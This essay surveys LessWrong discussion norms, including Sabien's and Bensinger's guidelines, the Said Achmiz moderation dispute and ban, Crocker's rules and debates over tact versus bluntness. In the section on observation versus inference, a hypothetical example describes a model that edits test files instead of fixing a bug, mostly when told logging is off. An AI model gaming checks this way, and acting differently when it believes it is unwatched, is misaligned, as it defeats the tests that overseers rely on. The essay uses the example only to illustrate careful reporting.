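Sabien gives ten guidelines and a "zeroth" one, to expect good discussion to take effort. He spent over a year on drafts that tried to derive something like a list of norms from first principles, then gave up and wrote down what a dozen people he admired, including Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Habryka, did differently from everyone else. Sabien thinks these people do these things two to ten times as often as the median LessWrong user, but he chose both the people and the habits himself and reports no counts.

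He treats each guideline as a default, so someone who breaks one should have a specific reason and be willing to give it. Readers can also ask an author to follow a guideline, for instance by asking why the author believes something, and the author should normally take this as a friendly request.

Bensinger expected that others would not recognise his list as "the basics" either, and asked them to consider his rules before following them. He gave the rules names, such as "Experience-Owning", so that people could point out a lapse without giving an order.

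| Subject | *Basics* | *Elements* |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Say nothing straightforwardly false | Never try to give people a less accurate picture of the world |
| Confidence | Make clear roughly how sure you are | Try to quantify your uncertainty |
| Other explanations | Keep at least two hypotheses that fit what you know | Ask what evidence rules out the alternatives, including other people's |
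| Other people's words | Separate what they said from what it implies, and let them correct a bad first attempt | Separate what they said, what they meant and what you infer about them |
| Other people's minds | Meet the highest standard before describing their thoughts or values | Present your impressions as your own |
| Direction | Aim for convergence on truth, and act as if others do too | Know why you are having the conversation, and focus on cruxes |
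| Treatment of others | No separate rule | No threats or coercion; prefer rewards to punishments and civility to incivility |

The two rules on honesty forbid different things. "Every alignment researcher worries about deception" breaks Sabien's rule if even one researcher doesn't worry about it, although few readers would take the sentence literally. A developer who reports the one safety test a model passed and leaves out the four it failed breaks Bensinger's rule without saying anything false. A later reviewer thought Bensinger's rule went too far, because a teacher may reasonably replace an accurate but useless mental model with a rougher one that people can apply.

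Bensinger's rules can also conflict. "Localizability" means that a critic may nearly always address one small point without judging the whole argument. "Goodwill" means erring towards civility and forgiveness. In the dispute over Achmiz, his defenders could have cited localizability, and the moderators could have cited goodwill.

### Separating an inference from an observation

Sabien's second guideline is to track which of your claims are observations and which are inferences, and to make the difference clear to readers. One of his examples moves from "Keto works" to a record of what someone ate, how they checked that the diet was having its intended effect on their body, and how much weight they lost.

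Suppose an alignment post contains this sentence:

> The model cheated because it knew nobody was checking.

Nobody observed the model knowing anything, and "cheated" is also an interpretation. Under Sabien's guideline, the author might write:

> In 34 of 200 runs, the model edited the test file instead of fixing the bug. It did this in 31 of the 100 runs where the prompt said logging was off, and in 3 of the other 100. I infer that it uses the prompt to judge whether anyone will check.

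A reader can now accept the counts and reject the explanation. Perhaps the model took "logging is off" to mean that the files were scratch copies it could edit. The author could test this by turning logging off and telling the model not to touch the tests. The revised version is about six times as long, so writing a whole post this way would be impractical, but Sabien also accepts authors who are ready to make the distinction when asked.

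### A sign in a shared garden

One reader of the *Basics* felt as if someone had put up a list of rules for visitors in a garden where the reader spent time. The reader thought regulars would know they could ignore the sign, but newcomers wouldn't, and would have preferred one that said "I personally think these norms would be neat, here's why". Another reader wanted Sabien's name in the title, and added that Sabien had blocked some of the people who disagreed with him, so they couldn't argue in the comments.

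A moderator who selected the post for wider promotion said that this did not make its guidelines LessWrong's norms. But the moderator Raemon (Raymond Arnold) partly shared the readers' concern. In comments that Habryka reprinted, he called it "a little sketchy" to claim the title of "The Basics" while blocking a critic. He thought authors should generally be free to block people, but not on posts that try to change sitewide norms. The site's *New User's Guide*, published that May, links to Bensinger's list.

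The blocked critic was Zack Davis, who later defended steelmanning against Bensinger. He objected to more than the titles of the two codes. He compared "rationalist discourse" to "physicist motors". Every motor obeys the laws of physics, and an engineer can use those laws to explain why a design wastes energy, but no single style of motor belongs to physicists. Davis thinks the basics of rationality are also laws, such as the laws of probability, which determine how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. He wanted anyone who called a rule of conduct "rationalist" to explain how it follows from those laws. He asked, for example, why a group that prefers punishments to rewards would be more likely to get the wrong answer.

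Some readers used the comparison to argue against him. One pointed out that all motors obey physics but not all discussion leads people to the truth, so it makes sense to have a name for the kind that does. Another noted that people built water wheels by intuition for centuries, until engineers who used physics made much better ones. Bensinger agreed that Goodwill looked a bit odd on the list. He suspected that something like it was necessary for most discussions that reliably lead people to the truth, but he wasn't sure why. One commenter suggested that people tend to hear disagreement as hostility, and then defend their side instead of weighing the evidence.

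Davis is right that no theorem of probability requires civility. But the theorems apply to evidence people already have, and a forum also needs people to contribute evidence. Neither Davis's laws nor Sabien's list of admired writers can show whether a rule of conduct helps with that, because the answer depends on how people behave.

Davis also objected to Sabien's rule about aiming for convergence, which he compared to discouraging betting. A betting market's forecasts improve because people who think the price is wrong bet against it. If they tried to agree with the price, nobody would correct it. Two people who each look for the truth may end up agreeing, but agreement should not be their goal. Sabien was angry that Davis had ignored part of the guideline's longer explanation, which warns against simply moving towards the other person. Davis knew the passage but did not think it answered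 his objection, though he admitted that he perhaps should have quoted it. One reader could not think of any behaviour that aims for truth but not for convergence on truth.

### Norms built into the software

LessWrong also encourages some of these habits through its design. Readers can vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, and can attach labelled reactions such as "crux", "changed my mind" and "too combative". These reactions make it easy to acknowledge a good point or complain about tone without starting another argument. When a comment by Achmiz set off a new dispute in 2025, four people, including the post's author, marked it as too combative.

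Other features restrict commenting. According to Davis's *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), since 2018 an author with 50 karma has been able to ban a commenter from posts on their personal blog, and an author with 2,000 karma has been able to ban one from their front-page posts. A public page lists these bans. Moderators can also impose a rate limit on how often someone may comment.

Achmiz once called authors' power to ban commenters from their posts perhaps the worst feature of LessWrong for rational discussion. An author can use a ban to remove an abusive commenter or a critic with a good argument, and a reader who sees no objections under a post can't tell whether there were none or the author had banned the people who would have made them. In response to such worries, Raemon said that authors need to enjoy using the site and that a banned critic can still publish a separate post.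 One user proposed, as a compromise, that each post link to a list of the people its author had banned.

### Said Achmiz, 2017 to 2025

Said Achmiz first commented on LessWrong in 2010. He built or helped maintain several related sites, including GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong. He often asked authors for an example or a definition, and if the answer didn't satisfy him, he said so.

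Achmiz received his first warning on the rebuilt site in 2017, for a comment on a post that asked why double crux had not caught on. Davis reports that Achmiz called the technique's origin at CFAR "an anti-endorsement". The moderator wanted him to mark this as his own opinion, but Davis points out that the comment began with "My take". Moderators told Achmiz that they would ban him if he didn't change his behaviour, and he said he would rather leave. He stayed without changing his behaviour, and they did not ban him.

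In 2018, Benjamin Hoffman (Benquo) wrote a post about teaching that used yeast as an example. Achmiz replied by quoting two passages and adding only "Hm." One passage criticised schools for losing touch with everyday life, and the other recommended the sort of skills found in time-travel stories. The thread grew to about 32,000 words. Another moderator, Ben Pace, then warned Achmiz about asking authors for more interpretive work than he offered in return, and said a second warning would bring a month's suspension. Raemon recalled that Achmiz mostly stopped doing this for a couple of years.

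The next official action followed a 2023 conflict, spread over many posts, between Achmiz and Sabien, who wanted different kinds of forum. Sabien wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day, and had written a post against critics who, in his view, destroy collaboration by questioning everything. He had blocked Achmiz, among others.

In *Preliminary Verdict (but not “operationalization” of verdict)*, Raemon (2023) suspended both users until they agreed to change, accepted a technical limit or stopped commenting on other people's posts. He compared them to people trying to be good citizens of a different country from the one LessWrong was trying to be. He considered most of Achmiz's comments reasonable and especially valued his resistance to fashionable ideas. He thought the harm came from long exchanges after the first couple of comments.

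Sabien was willing to accept most versions of those terms. He also predicted that many valued authors who had left would have been more likely to stay if moderation had been closer to what he wanted. He suggested surveying about ten of them and said he would change his mind if, for example, five out of eight disagreed. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. Achmiz was limited to three comments per post per week for three months.

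In a comment under the ban announcement, Habryka called this conflict one of the most understandable cases of Achmiz behaving badly, because Habryka had also been drawn into aggressive arguments with Sabien. He did not intend the conflict to be a major part of his case for the ban.

That case escalated in the summer of 2025, when an author banned Achmiz from his posts. Achmiz responded on his own page of short notes, and other users revived the argument over whether authors should have that power. Habryka estimated that this thread and three earlier ones about Achmiz contained about 190,000 words. On 22 August, Habryka announced Achmiz's ban from the site.

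### Habryka's case for the ban

Habryka describes two ways a forum can go wrong. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations and offer only vague praise. In the "sneer attractor", they win approval by mocking others without saying clearly what is wrong. He accepts that Achmiz helped protect LessWrong from the first, but thinks Achmiz pushed it towards the second.

Habryka guesses that an adequate reply to a critical comment takes about five times as long to write as the comment. At that rate, someone who spends an hour a day asking critical questions creates five hours of work for authors. He thinks this is fine among people who trust one another, but that a hostile critic could use it to overwhelm almost any author, however good the post, much as attackers overwhelm a website with requests.

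An author could choose not to reply, but Habryka says readers would hold this against them. He quotes Achmiz, who wrote that authors must always answer simple requests for clarification, and that readers should assume an author who doesn't answer is ignorant. Moderators had told Achmiz that most of the site's users disagreed. Habryka thinks this did not help, because few authors had read that exchange and each new question from Achmiz implied the same obligation.

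Habryka also holds commenters partly responsible for the subtext of what they write. One misreading is no offence. But if many readers repeatedly find contempt in someone's comments, and the supposed misreading helps that person in arguments, they can't avoid responsibility by saying they only asked a question. He adds an argument from the economics of crime. If someone gains g from an offence and has a probability p of being caught, a penalty c deters them only if

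p × c > g

If moderators catch one case in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Habryka would punish veiled aggression more severely than an open insult because it is harder to prove.

The formula works for offences such as fare-dodging, where an inspector can check for a ticket. With subtext, the chance of catching someone is low because it is hard to tell whether they did anything wrong, so a heavier penalty also does more harm to people who meant only what they wrote. Sabien's rule about inference also matters here, because readers of the thread about yeast can see two quotations and "Hm." but have to infer the sneer.

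Habryka considered appointing a panel of judges, but took personal responsibility because he thought committees tend to make decisions that are easy to defend rather than good. He allowed Achmiz to reply under the announcement for two weeks. According to Davis, Habryka never switched on the software ban, because he trusted Achmiz not to post.

### Achmiz, Davis and Benquo respond

Achmiz objected to the announcement's opening, in which Habryka says he spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to get Achmiz to understand how to be a good commenter. Achmiz said they disagreed about how to run a forum, and that he could equally claim to have spent years trying to make Habryka understand. Habryka answered that he had written "by my lights" to mark the claim as a personal judgement.

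Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who keeps interrupting a university seminar with questions that are easy to answer. Achmiz suggested counting how often he asked for examples and how often anyone easily supplied them. If people seldom did, he was not wasting their time in the way Habryka described. Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would not settle the dispute, since a question can be hard to answer because the claim is empty or because a good answer takes hours.

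Achmiz denied calling for anyone to punish authors who used their moderation tools, and said he had only argued against the tools. He also disputed Habryka's claim that he had put little work into the thread about yeast. Achmiz had written more than a dozen further comments there, totalling almost 6,000 words, and Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time. As alternatives to a ban, Achmiz proposed a way to hide a user's comments, separate sections with different standards of rigour, or explicit rules against certain kinds of comment.

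Davis's defence runs to 18,000 words. He calls Achmiz a friend and the wisest person he knows, and says Achmiz improved his writing by refusing to pretend that a confusing passage was clear. Davis's most practical argument is that authors who disliked Achmiz could already ban him from their posts, and eight had done so. Banning him everywhere also denied his criticism to authors who wanted it.

Davis does not think it matters that answers take five times as much effort to write as questions, because readers know this and give more credit for answers. If a question is bad, readers can downvote it and think no less of an author who ignores it. One commenter replied that they could not recall many cases of readers downvoting questions that missed the point.

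He also says Habryka misrepresented Achmiz's view on replying. On the same day as the comment Habryka quotes, Achmiz explained that someone other than the author could answer, or link to an answer elsewhere. Habryka linked to this explanation, but only in a footnote. In 2023 Achmiz wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore comments they considered useless. The clarified view is milder, but under it an author still loses standing by ignoring a question that Achmiz considers good.

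Davis defends this last part as a matter of probability, because authors who can't answer are more likely to stay silent. How much silence proves depends on how often other authors are silent too. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that an author could answer a question. Authors who could answer ignore such questions 60% of the time because they are busy, and authors who couldn't ignore them 95% of the time. After seeing no reply, the reader should still be about 72% sure that the author could have answered:

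(0.80 × 0.60) ÷ (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

Davis is right that silence is evidence, but on these figures it is much too weak to justify calling the author ignorant.

Habryka had complained that Achmiz's contempt was hidden, and said he could have handled open disdain. But when Davis openly wrote in July 2025 that moderators should not pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language could get him banned. Davis concludes that moderators object to negative judgements of particular people, whether open or hidden. A moderator can consistently forbid both open and veiled insults while allowing plain criticism, but Davis says Habryka refused to explain what kinds of open aggression he would allow, which left commenters to guess.

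Davis then speculates that Achmiz's real offence was refusing to protect insiders' reputations. He says he is less confident about this. The claim is also open to his own objection to Habryka, because it attributes motives to people who deny them.

Hoffman's *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025) fits neither side. He thought banning Achmiz was "stupid" but not exactly wrong. He found Achmiz rude, quick to take offence and poor at telling which demands for rigour mattered. When he asked Davis for Achmiz's best comments, most seemed to him to be about procedure. But he thought people who write foolish comments that upset nobody do more damage, and that the community had ignored much larger failures, including the failure of MIRI's political strategy for AI safety.

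### Which authors left because of him?

Habryka states in a footnote that many top authors named Achmiz as a main reason for not posting or commenting. In June 2025 he had guessed that this was true of more than half the authors with over ten posts that Achmiz had commented on, and he listed several. Davis checked the claim against public comments for some of them and wrote to others.

| Author | Habryka's account | The author's own words |
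|---|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Did not want to post because of Achmiz | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Discouraged by him | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Scott Alexander | Discouraged by him | Had "no direct opinion" and recalled no personal experience of him |
| Jacob Falkovich | Discouraged by him | Wrote in 2018 that his negative impression had become positive |
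| Benjamin Hoffman | Achmiz played a "non-trivial role" in his leaving | Mainly blamed the moderators' conduct and low-value comments |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Discouraged by him | Davis could not reach him |

Habryka replied that Achmiz's name came up when he talked to Alexander around 2019, and that he might have spoken to Falkovich before the 2018 comment. In May 2026, Alexander told Davis that he didn't remember and basically trusted Habryka, so these private conversations can't settle the question.

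Hoffman's case suggests that authors may not know why they left either. In July 2025 he told Davis that the argument with Achmiz might have finally made him leave. Davis pointed out that Hoffman had published 21 posts in the two years after the argument, and Hoffman concluded that it could not have been the reason. But a private 2018 chat that Hoffman released shows that he was angry enough at the time to plan to delete any comment by Achmiz that annoyed him. Habryka had agreed with him then that the comments in that thread did more harm than good.

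Achmiz claimed that no top author had ever been shown to have said what Habryka reported. He argued that if someone presents a black raven as a white one, you should doubt their other sightings too. That doubt is fair, but it can't show that no top author said it, and Habryka then found Sabien's statement. Habryka also quoted Lukas Gloor, who in 2023 had found Achmiz's questions among the most off-putting things about the site. A year later, Gloor added that he had since liked some of Achmiz's comments and remembered none that bothered him.

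The moderators' private records are stronger evidence, if accurate. In 2023 Raemon could recall complaints from seven non-moderators with more than 2,000 karma. One said Achmiz was the reason they had left, and three or four said that behaviour like his made them take part less or avoid certain conversations. Outsiders can't check this. They also can't count the people who read a hostile thread and never posted, or the careful authors who came to LessWrong because someone like Achmiz would test their work.

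Habryka says he would have made the same decision even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself. Davis applies the rule of expected evidence, answering that if those comments were driving people away, Habryka should have expected complaints, so their absence would have counted against his theory. Even if Habryka didn't base his decision on the complaints, their number and accuracy still matter to whether he was right about the harm.

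Anyone with access to the site's data could compare authors whose early posts received a critical comment from Achmiz with authors whose similar posts did not, and see which group kept writing. That would be better than trading quotations, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### The argument in 2026

Davis's essay reopened the dispute in 2026. One commenter distinguished two kinds of criticism that people had been calling nitpicking. If a mathematician starts a sum at 0 when it should start at 1, a reader who points this out is helpful, even if the proof works once corrected. If someone says they need to fill their car with gas, a reader who explains that only the tank holds gas is just annoying. The commenter thought Achmiz's critics accused him of the second kind, while his defenders thought the critics were attacking the first. On a quick reading, the commenter put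 the "Hm." about yeast in the second group. Davis replied that many people who complain about the second kind just don't want criticism.

Vaniver, a board member of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said the two sides weighed the same things differently. He thought moderators had to count it against a comment if it made other people less willing to take part, whereas Achmiz and Davis seemed to give some of these effects no weight. Davis denied giving them no weight, but said that talk of weighing them gives people an excuse to stop aiming for the ideal. Another commenter had found Achmiz's presence reassuring and had planned posts partly with his objections in mind, but still thought Habryka was right to ban him because the moderators could not keep bearing the burden of these disputes.

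The sides also disagree about how freely users may discuss the ban. After the announcement, a user posted to ask which top authors Achmiz had driven away. Habryka removed the post from the site's listings and moved the question to the comments under his announcement. He wanted to avoid repeating the argument in many separate posts, and said that moderators often move threads. Davis looked through 80 unlisted posts and found no other case of moderators doing this to an established user's post against the user's wishes.

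The ban is due to end in August 2028. Davis still posts on LessWrong, but he now thinks of it as infrastructure, like Twitter, and advises writers to keep the main copy of their work on their own blogs.

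## Crocker's rules, bluntness and niceness

LessWrong's moderators can limit how harsh a critic may be. The best-known way for an author to invite harsher criticism is to declare Crocker's rules. According to LessWrong's reference page *Crocker's Rules*, a person who declares them allows others to "optimize their messages for information", even at the expense of that person's feelings. The person also accepts full responsibility for their own mind, so if a message offends them, it is their own fault.

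People can declare Crocker's rules only for messages they receive. An author who writes "Crocker's rules" at the top of a post allows readers to call the argument stupid, but doesn't gain permission to be equally blunt with them. No one can impose the rules on a whole forum or use them to exclude people who haven't accepted them.

### The mailing-list argument of 1999

In the late 1990s Lee Daniel Crocker, an American programmer who later rewrote Wikipedia's software, belonged to the Extropians, a society of futurists. Yudkowsky also used their mailing list, where members argued in September 1999 about what Crocker's rules meant. In *Crocker's Rules (WAS: Women, fire...)*, Yudkowsky (1999) took them to mean "Anyone can say anything they want to me", with any offence his own fault, and rejected the reading "I can say anything I want to anyone". He declared the rules for his own benefit, so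 that people could tell him unpleasant truths quickly, and he expected nothing in return.

Other members misread Crocker's rules at once. Hal Finney (1999), in *Re: Crocker's Rules*, objected that people who followed them would constantly offend everyone else and then waste time repairing the damage. He also thought that people who tried to ignore insults might only hide their hurt until it became resentment. He preferred a maxim from computer protocol design: be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. Yudkowsky replied that the rules were "about what you read, not what you write", and that Finney's maxim was much the same idea. Crocker wrote that he too tried to follow the maxim, and complained only about people so fragile that the honest content of a message offends them.

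Dan Fabulich raised a harder objection. He argued that if the rules are as good as their supporters claim, everybody ought to follow them. But then nobody would have much reason to be polite, so a rule about how people receive messages would also change what they send. Yudkowsky answered that universal adoption would be good, but that he saw no overriding moral obligation to follow the rules. He had already told Finney that he didn't want people to adopt them under peer pressure. Such pressure could easily arise on a forum whose members admire anyone who takes criticism well.

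Yudkowsky explained that Crocker's rules exclude the complaint "I am offended; therefore you should not post", but still allow complaints that a message is spam or off topic.

### Blunt, direct or merely rude

Crocker's rules are easy to confuse with simple directness and with radical honesty, which means saying whatever you think to everyone. According to the reference page, the rules, unlike radical honesty, encourage tact towards anyone who hasn't accepted them.

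Suppose an author tests a safety method on one model and claims that it works on models in general.

| Practice | What someone might write |
|---|---|
| Softened criticism | "Lovely result! It might be interesting to try other models at some point." |
| Directness | "You tested one model, so you can't claim that this works in general." |
| Radical honesty | "You can't claim that from one model. I also found the post dull, and I've never liked your writing." |
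| Insult | "Only an idiot would generalise from one model." |
| Declaring Crocker's rules (the author) | "Tell me what's wrong with this, and don't worry about my feelings." |

The direct comment is the most useful of the four criticisms. The softened one makes fixing a serious flaw sound optional, and the insult mentions the flaw but obscures it with a false claim about the author. Crocker's rules help if they lead critics to write the direct comment instead of the softened one, but add little if they only lead critics who would have been direct to be insulting.

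*Crocker's Rules: How far to take it?*, a LessWrong post, describes a writer, Alan, whose friends soften their criticism of his essays until he can't tell what they think. He declares Crocker's rules and begs them to be frank, but they stay polite, which the post calls "downright rude". A commenter suggested that the friends may doubt that Alan is sincere or that he can keep his promise. Making the declaration takes no effort, so friends who have seen Alan sulk over a bad review have good reason to ignore it.

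An author who accepts Crocker's rules on a public forum can't waive other readers' right to be offended. Commenters on *Too many lords, not enough stewards* (2018), an article on the Linux news site LWN, discussed a proposal for kernel developers to declare Crocker's rules on their mailing lists. One of them imagined Bob calling Alice a moron. Alice has accepted the rules and shrugs it off, but Eve, who silently agreed with Alice, feels that the insult applies to her too and becomes reluctant to join in.

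An author can avoid this problem by collecting blunt comments somewhere else. In *I declare Crocker's Rules today*, Kuhn applied the rules only to a feedback form, which closed that Wednesday night. A time limit like this also lets anyone unsure whether they have the temperament try the rules without a long commitment.

### Davis's argument against tact

Crocker's rules leave politeness in place for everyone who hasn't declared them. Davis (2023), in *Lack of Social Grace Is an Epistemic Virtue*, argues that politeness itself gets in the way of the truth. His main argument has three steps:

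1. Politeness is largely a way of hiding information that someone would prefer not to come out. That is why people distinguish an honest opinion from "just being polite".
2. An ideal reasoner would never prefer to be without information, because it can't expect to make worse decisions by knowing more.
3. Ideal honest reasoners would therefore have no social graces, and people who try to imitate them will sometimes be ruder than custom allows.

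Davis also retells a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos. Niels Bohr, a far more senior physicist, asked to speak to Feynman before meeting the others, because Feynman was the only one not afraid to tell him that an idea was crazy. Feynman said he never noticed whom he was talking to because he was worrying about the physics. Davis thinks fussing over rank and phrasing would have distracted Feynman from the physics. He wants his own readers to focus on the ideas in the same way, and they needn't check their interpretation with him before publishing a critique.

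His conclusion is narrower than his title may suggest. He calls a lack of grace an "epistemic" virtue, meaning one that helps people find the truth, but says it is probably not great for people trying to live normal lives.

The second step is a standard result in decision theory, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a researcher is thinking of spending a year on a method that has a 60% chance of succeeding. Success would be worth 10 points to her and failure would cost her 10, so starting the project is worth

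0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If a colleague could tell her beforehand whether the method will work, she would start only if the answer was yes, and her expected value would be 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. The information is worth 4 points, even if it is unpleasant to hear.

But she gets those 4 points only if she understands the message and acts on it. If the probability of that is a, she ends up with 2 + 4a points on average. Suppose she understands a blunt message 95% of the time, but is so annoyed that she acts on only 60% of those she understands. Then a is 0.57, and she averages 4.3 points. If she understands a tactful message only 70% of the time but then acts on it 95% of the time, a is about 0.67, and she averages 4.7. If she has declared Crocker's rules and can live up to them, she might act on 95% of the blunt messages she understands, which would raise her average to 5.6.

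These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Davis worries that readers miss the point of tactful messages, while his critics worry that readers stop listening to blunt ones. Whether tact or bluntness works better depends on the reader, so a single rule for every author is unlikely to be right.

### What his readers objected to

One commenter under Davis's post pointed out that information can hurt even an ideal reasoner if an enemy selects it and the reasoner doesn't know this. Another disputed the third step, arguing that ideal reasoners don't need to stop and think, but a person trying to reason like one should probably do so more often. In the same way, tact might help people reason well even if ideal reasoners have no use for it.

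The Feynman story is also weaker evidence than it looks. As a reader noted, everyone else in it was too scared to speak, so nobody politely told Bohr "I don't think that will work". The story therefore shows that blunt criticism is better than silence, but not that it is better than polite criticism. Another commenter thought that Feynman's style suits perhaps one person in ten thousand, because it works only for people who are nearly always right, and that everyone else should give their evidence as well as their verdict.

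A programmer gave an example of a useful softener. While investigating a database problem, they had written that they "thought" transactions wouldn't wait for a lock unless someone requested it, and that they didn't think anyone had, but "maybe I'm wrong there?" The first belief was wrong, and the team needed to know that. A flat statement might have discouraged colleagues from checking it. Hedges can soften a claim and also show how sure the writer is, so a critic who removes them for the sake of honesty may also remove true information about the writer's confidence.

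Other readers said that polite phrases often hide nothing, because everyone knows the code. A man told that a woman is "a little out of your league" understands what the speaker thinks of his looks. Davis replied that codes exist so that some people will understand and others won't, as when someone offers a bribe in words that a witness couldn't report. That is true of some codes, but a code can also fail when nobody means to hide anything. A British commenter on a later post said that "It's not ideal" can describe anything from lukewarm tea to the outbreak of a world war, which foreigners may not realise. Alignment researchers come from many countries, so they have a practical reason to prefer plain statements.

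Davis later restated his thesis more modestly, writing that people who want the most accurate shared beliefs will sometimes be ungraceful because grace sometimes requires obscuring the truth. He also accepted that a graceful culture could leave people less wrong about many things than some ruder cultures would. For example, a norm against sounding confident also prevents overconfidence.

### Tact as a skill

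Screwtape (2025) argues in *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill* that people can gain social grace without giving up honesty. He treats the two as separate scales on which people can improve. For example, he once asked someone, "why do you care about something boring like horses?", and she complained to the teachers. He learned nothing extra by being rude, and "What do you like about horses?" would have been just as honest. A commenter called the rude question bad reasoning too, because her interest was evidence that horses can be interesting and he had dismissed it before hearing her reasons.

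Screwtape estimates that people can say what they want both honestly and gracefully at least 95% of the time, and possibly 99%, though this is his impression from watching people rather than a count. He suggests that people who are surprised to be called rude probably lack the skill of doing both, while those who expected it may have chosen to be rude for a reason.

Readers raised two drawbacks of tact that he had played down. Learning tact takes effort, and so does finding the right words until it becomes a habit. Practice may also change what people care about, because someone who notices every small gain or loss of approval may become less willing to say something unpopular. Another reader recalled riding with a driver who was texting. As another car approached, the reader politely tried to get the driver's attention, failed, and had to shout.

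Forum commenters can usually take another minute to find a sentence that is just as clear but less insulting, because a comment rarely has to work within a second. This applies even to alignment researchers who believe a catastrophe is near and may feel they have no time to be polite.

### Niceness as an agreement, and authors who leave

*In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (Alexander, 2014) replies to an acquaintance who thought that people who care about a cause should fight for it with any weapon that works, including lies and insults. Scott Alexander's defence of niceness is often set against views like Davis's, which differ from the acquaintance's. Alexander argues that both sides can use such weapons. Catholics and Protestants are both better off when they stop killing each other, and also when they stop using the government to ban each other's worship. He thinks a norm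 against malicious lies can work the same way without anyone to enforce it, if people who keep to it seek one another out and exclude those who don't.

This is an argument against dishonesty and harassment, and a critic who bluntly says that a proof fails is guilty of neither. Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, complains that Alexander confuses breaking the norms of civilisation with being unpleasant, when someone can lie charmingly or tell the truth gruffly. Alexander didn't think niceness should always win. His *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016) lists cases where people are right to be unkind, such as refusing to return a repeat drunk driver's licence. The title suggests that a decision by a recognised authority, such as the ban on Achmiz, is easier to defend than many individuals each being nasty independently.

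The argument about authors leaving is a better answer to Davis. Readers learn only from people who keep posting, so a critic who improves one post but drives away its author may leave them knowing less. One commenter under Davis's post brought up a history of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in the 17th century. According to that history, gentlemanly manners were essential to early experimental science because they kept the conversation going. When two experiments gave conflicting results, members could look for a difference between them before deciding who was wrong. Another commenter argued that harsh phrasing makes people more eager to fight and less able to think, and counted thick skin, courage and tact as epistemic virtues.

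Some testimony on LessWrong supports this. When others called for harsher criticism to raise the standard of posts, one long-standing member asked authors what would make them write more. They said harsh comments were a huge drawback of posting there. But he didn't say how many people he had asked, and Hoffman's case showed that authors who leave may not know exactly why.

Davis's defenders can reply that a forum also loses people who are tired of vague praise. Davis says he has learned more from his combative friends. Even if that is true of him, it may be bad advice for a forum, because friends have chosen each other and already know that the other means well.

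The EA Forum has a somewhat gentler culture and runs a Draft Amnesty event where people can publish unfinished posts, but its users describe many of the same fears. One user compared it favourably with most internet forums, saying that its moderators are stricter about needless rudeness and that critics often begin with a clumsy "thanks for writing this". Yet the same user found that criticism in the comments discouraged posting more strongly than approval encouraged it. Another had heard from several prominent members of the movement that they hated posting there and were scared of the comments. Both users were replying to a post about harsh criticism, so they were probably more worried about it than the average user. Still, their accounts suggest that thanking authors doesn't remove the fear of being wrong in public.

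### Calling an argument dishonest

The hardest messages to soften are those that accuse someone of bad faith. Jessica Taylor's 2019 post "The AI Timelines Scam" had such an accusation in its title. From the title alone, a reader might expect any of these claims:

- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are wrong.
- The people making them gain money or status from the dates they give.
- Those gains bias the forecasts, perhaps without the forecasters noticing.
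- The forecasters know this and mislead people on purpose.

Calling forecasts a "scam" normally implies deliberate deception, which is much harder to prove than error or bias. A polite critic might say only that the forecasts are wrong, and so leave out the claim of bias too. "These forecasts are biased because early dates attract funding" is just as blunt as "scam" but makes the critic's claim clear.

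Two LessWrong users argued at length about this problem in general. One wanted to say that the process behind an opinion was untrustworthy, and found that the softer wordings people suggested left that out. The other replied that many readers would take such a statement as an attack, whatever the critic intended. The second user judged clarity by what readers understand, and pointed out that people associate "fraud" with lies that lead to fines or prison. A critic who uses the word for unconscious bias will therefore mislead readers, however carefully the critic defines it.

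They also drew opposite conclusions from the billions of dollars available to effective altruist causes. The first user thought the money made it more important to expose distorted reasoning and more likely that people would hide it. The second thought it made public accusations more dangerous, because a false one could ruin an organisation or split the community. He suggested starting such conversations in private and making them public later unless a participant had a good reason to object. The first user feared that rules about how to criticise would silence people who were right.

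They made some progress by using other rationalist conventions. The first user summarised the second's position, and the second accepted the summary as accurate. The first user then listed cruxes. One was whether public accusations would make donors and other powerful people stop listening altogether. The first user didn't think so, but would have changed approach if convinced. The second user admitted that hostile arguments ruined his sleep, and that this might be his real reason for wanting gentler ones.

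Some claims about other people are rude however a critic phrases them. For example, telling a researcher that he is deceiving himself implies that the critic understands him better than he understands himself. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that elaborate apologies can make this worse, because the target then looks unreasonable for being angry. The participant preferred writing "I know this is rude", so that the target feels free to object. A second participant thought this caveat mostly protects the critic from blame and does little for the target.

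Critics of an alignment argument can often be blunt without making its proponents defensive if they criticise the work and leave motives out. titotal's critique of AI 2027 had the blunt phrase "bad timeline models" in its title, but it criticised the models rather than the forecasters, who conceded several of its points. If titotal had called the forecast a scam, they would probably have begun by defending their honesty, and the errors would have been easier to overlook.

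## Names for bad arguments in debates about AI risk

Rationalists criticize the form of an argument more often than they accuse a forecaster of running a scam, and they have names for many of the ways an argument can go wrong. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, who coined one of these names, has remarked that people can cheat in argument in indefinitely many ways, and that showing how a trick works usually takes a detailed description. A name lets later writers refer to that description in a word or two, and may help them notice the same fault in their own drafts. But it also lets them accuse others of the fault without checking whether the description fits.

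### Motte-and-bailey

A medieval motte was a stone tower that was easy to defend but where no one wanted to be, and the bailey was the desirable but hard-to-defend open land around it. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) used the motte and bailey as a metaphor for authors who make an exciting but weak claim, retreat to a dull but safe one when criticized, and return to the exciting one when the critics leave.

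Scott Alexander, who helped popularise the term "motte and bailey", gives the example of "reality is socially constructed" in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). The claim is uncontroversial if it means people see the world through their society's categories, so that one culture calls a shade blue and another calls it green. It is much harder to defend if it means there are no facts beyond what a society believes.

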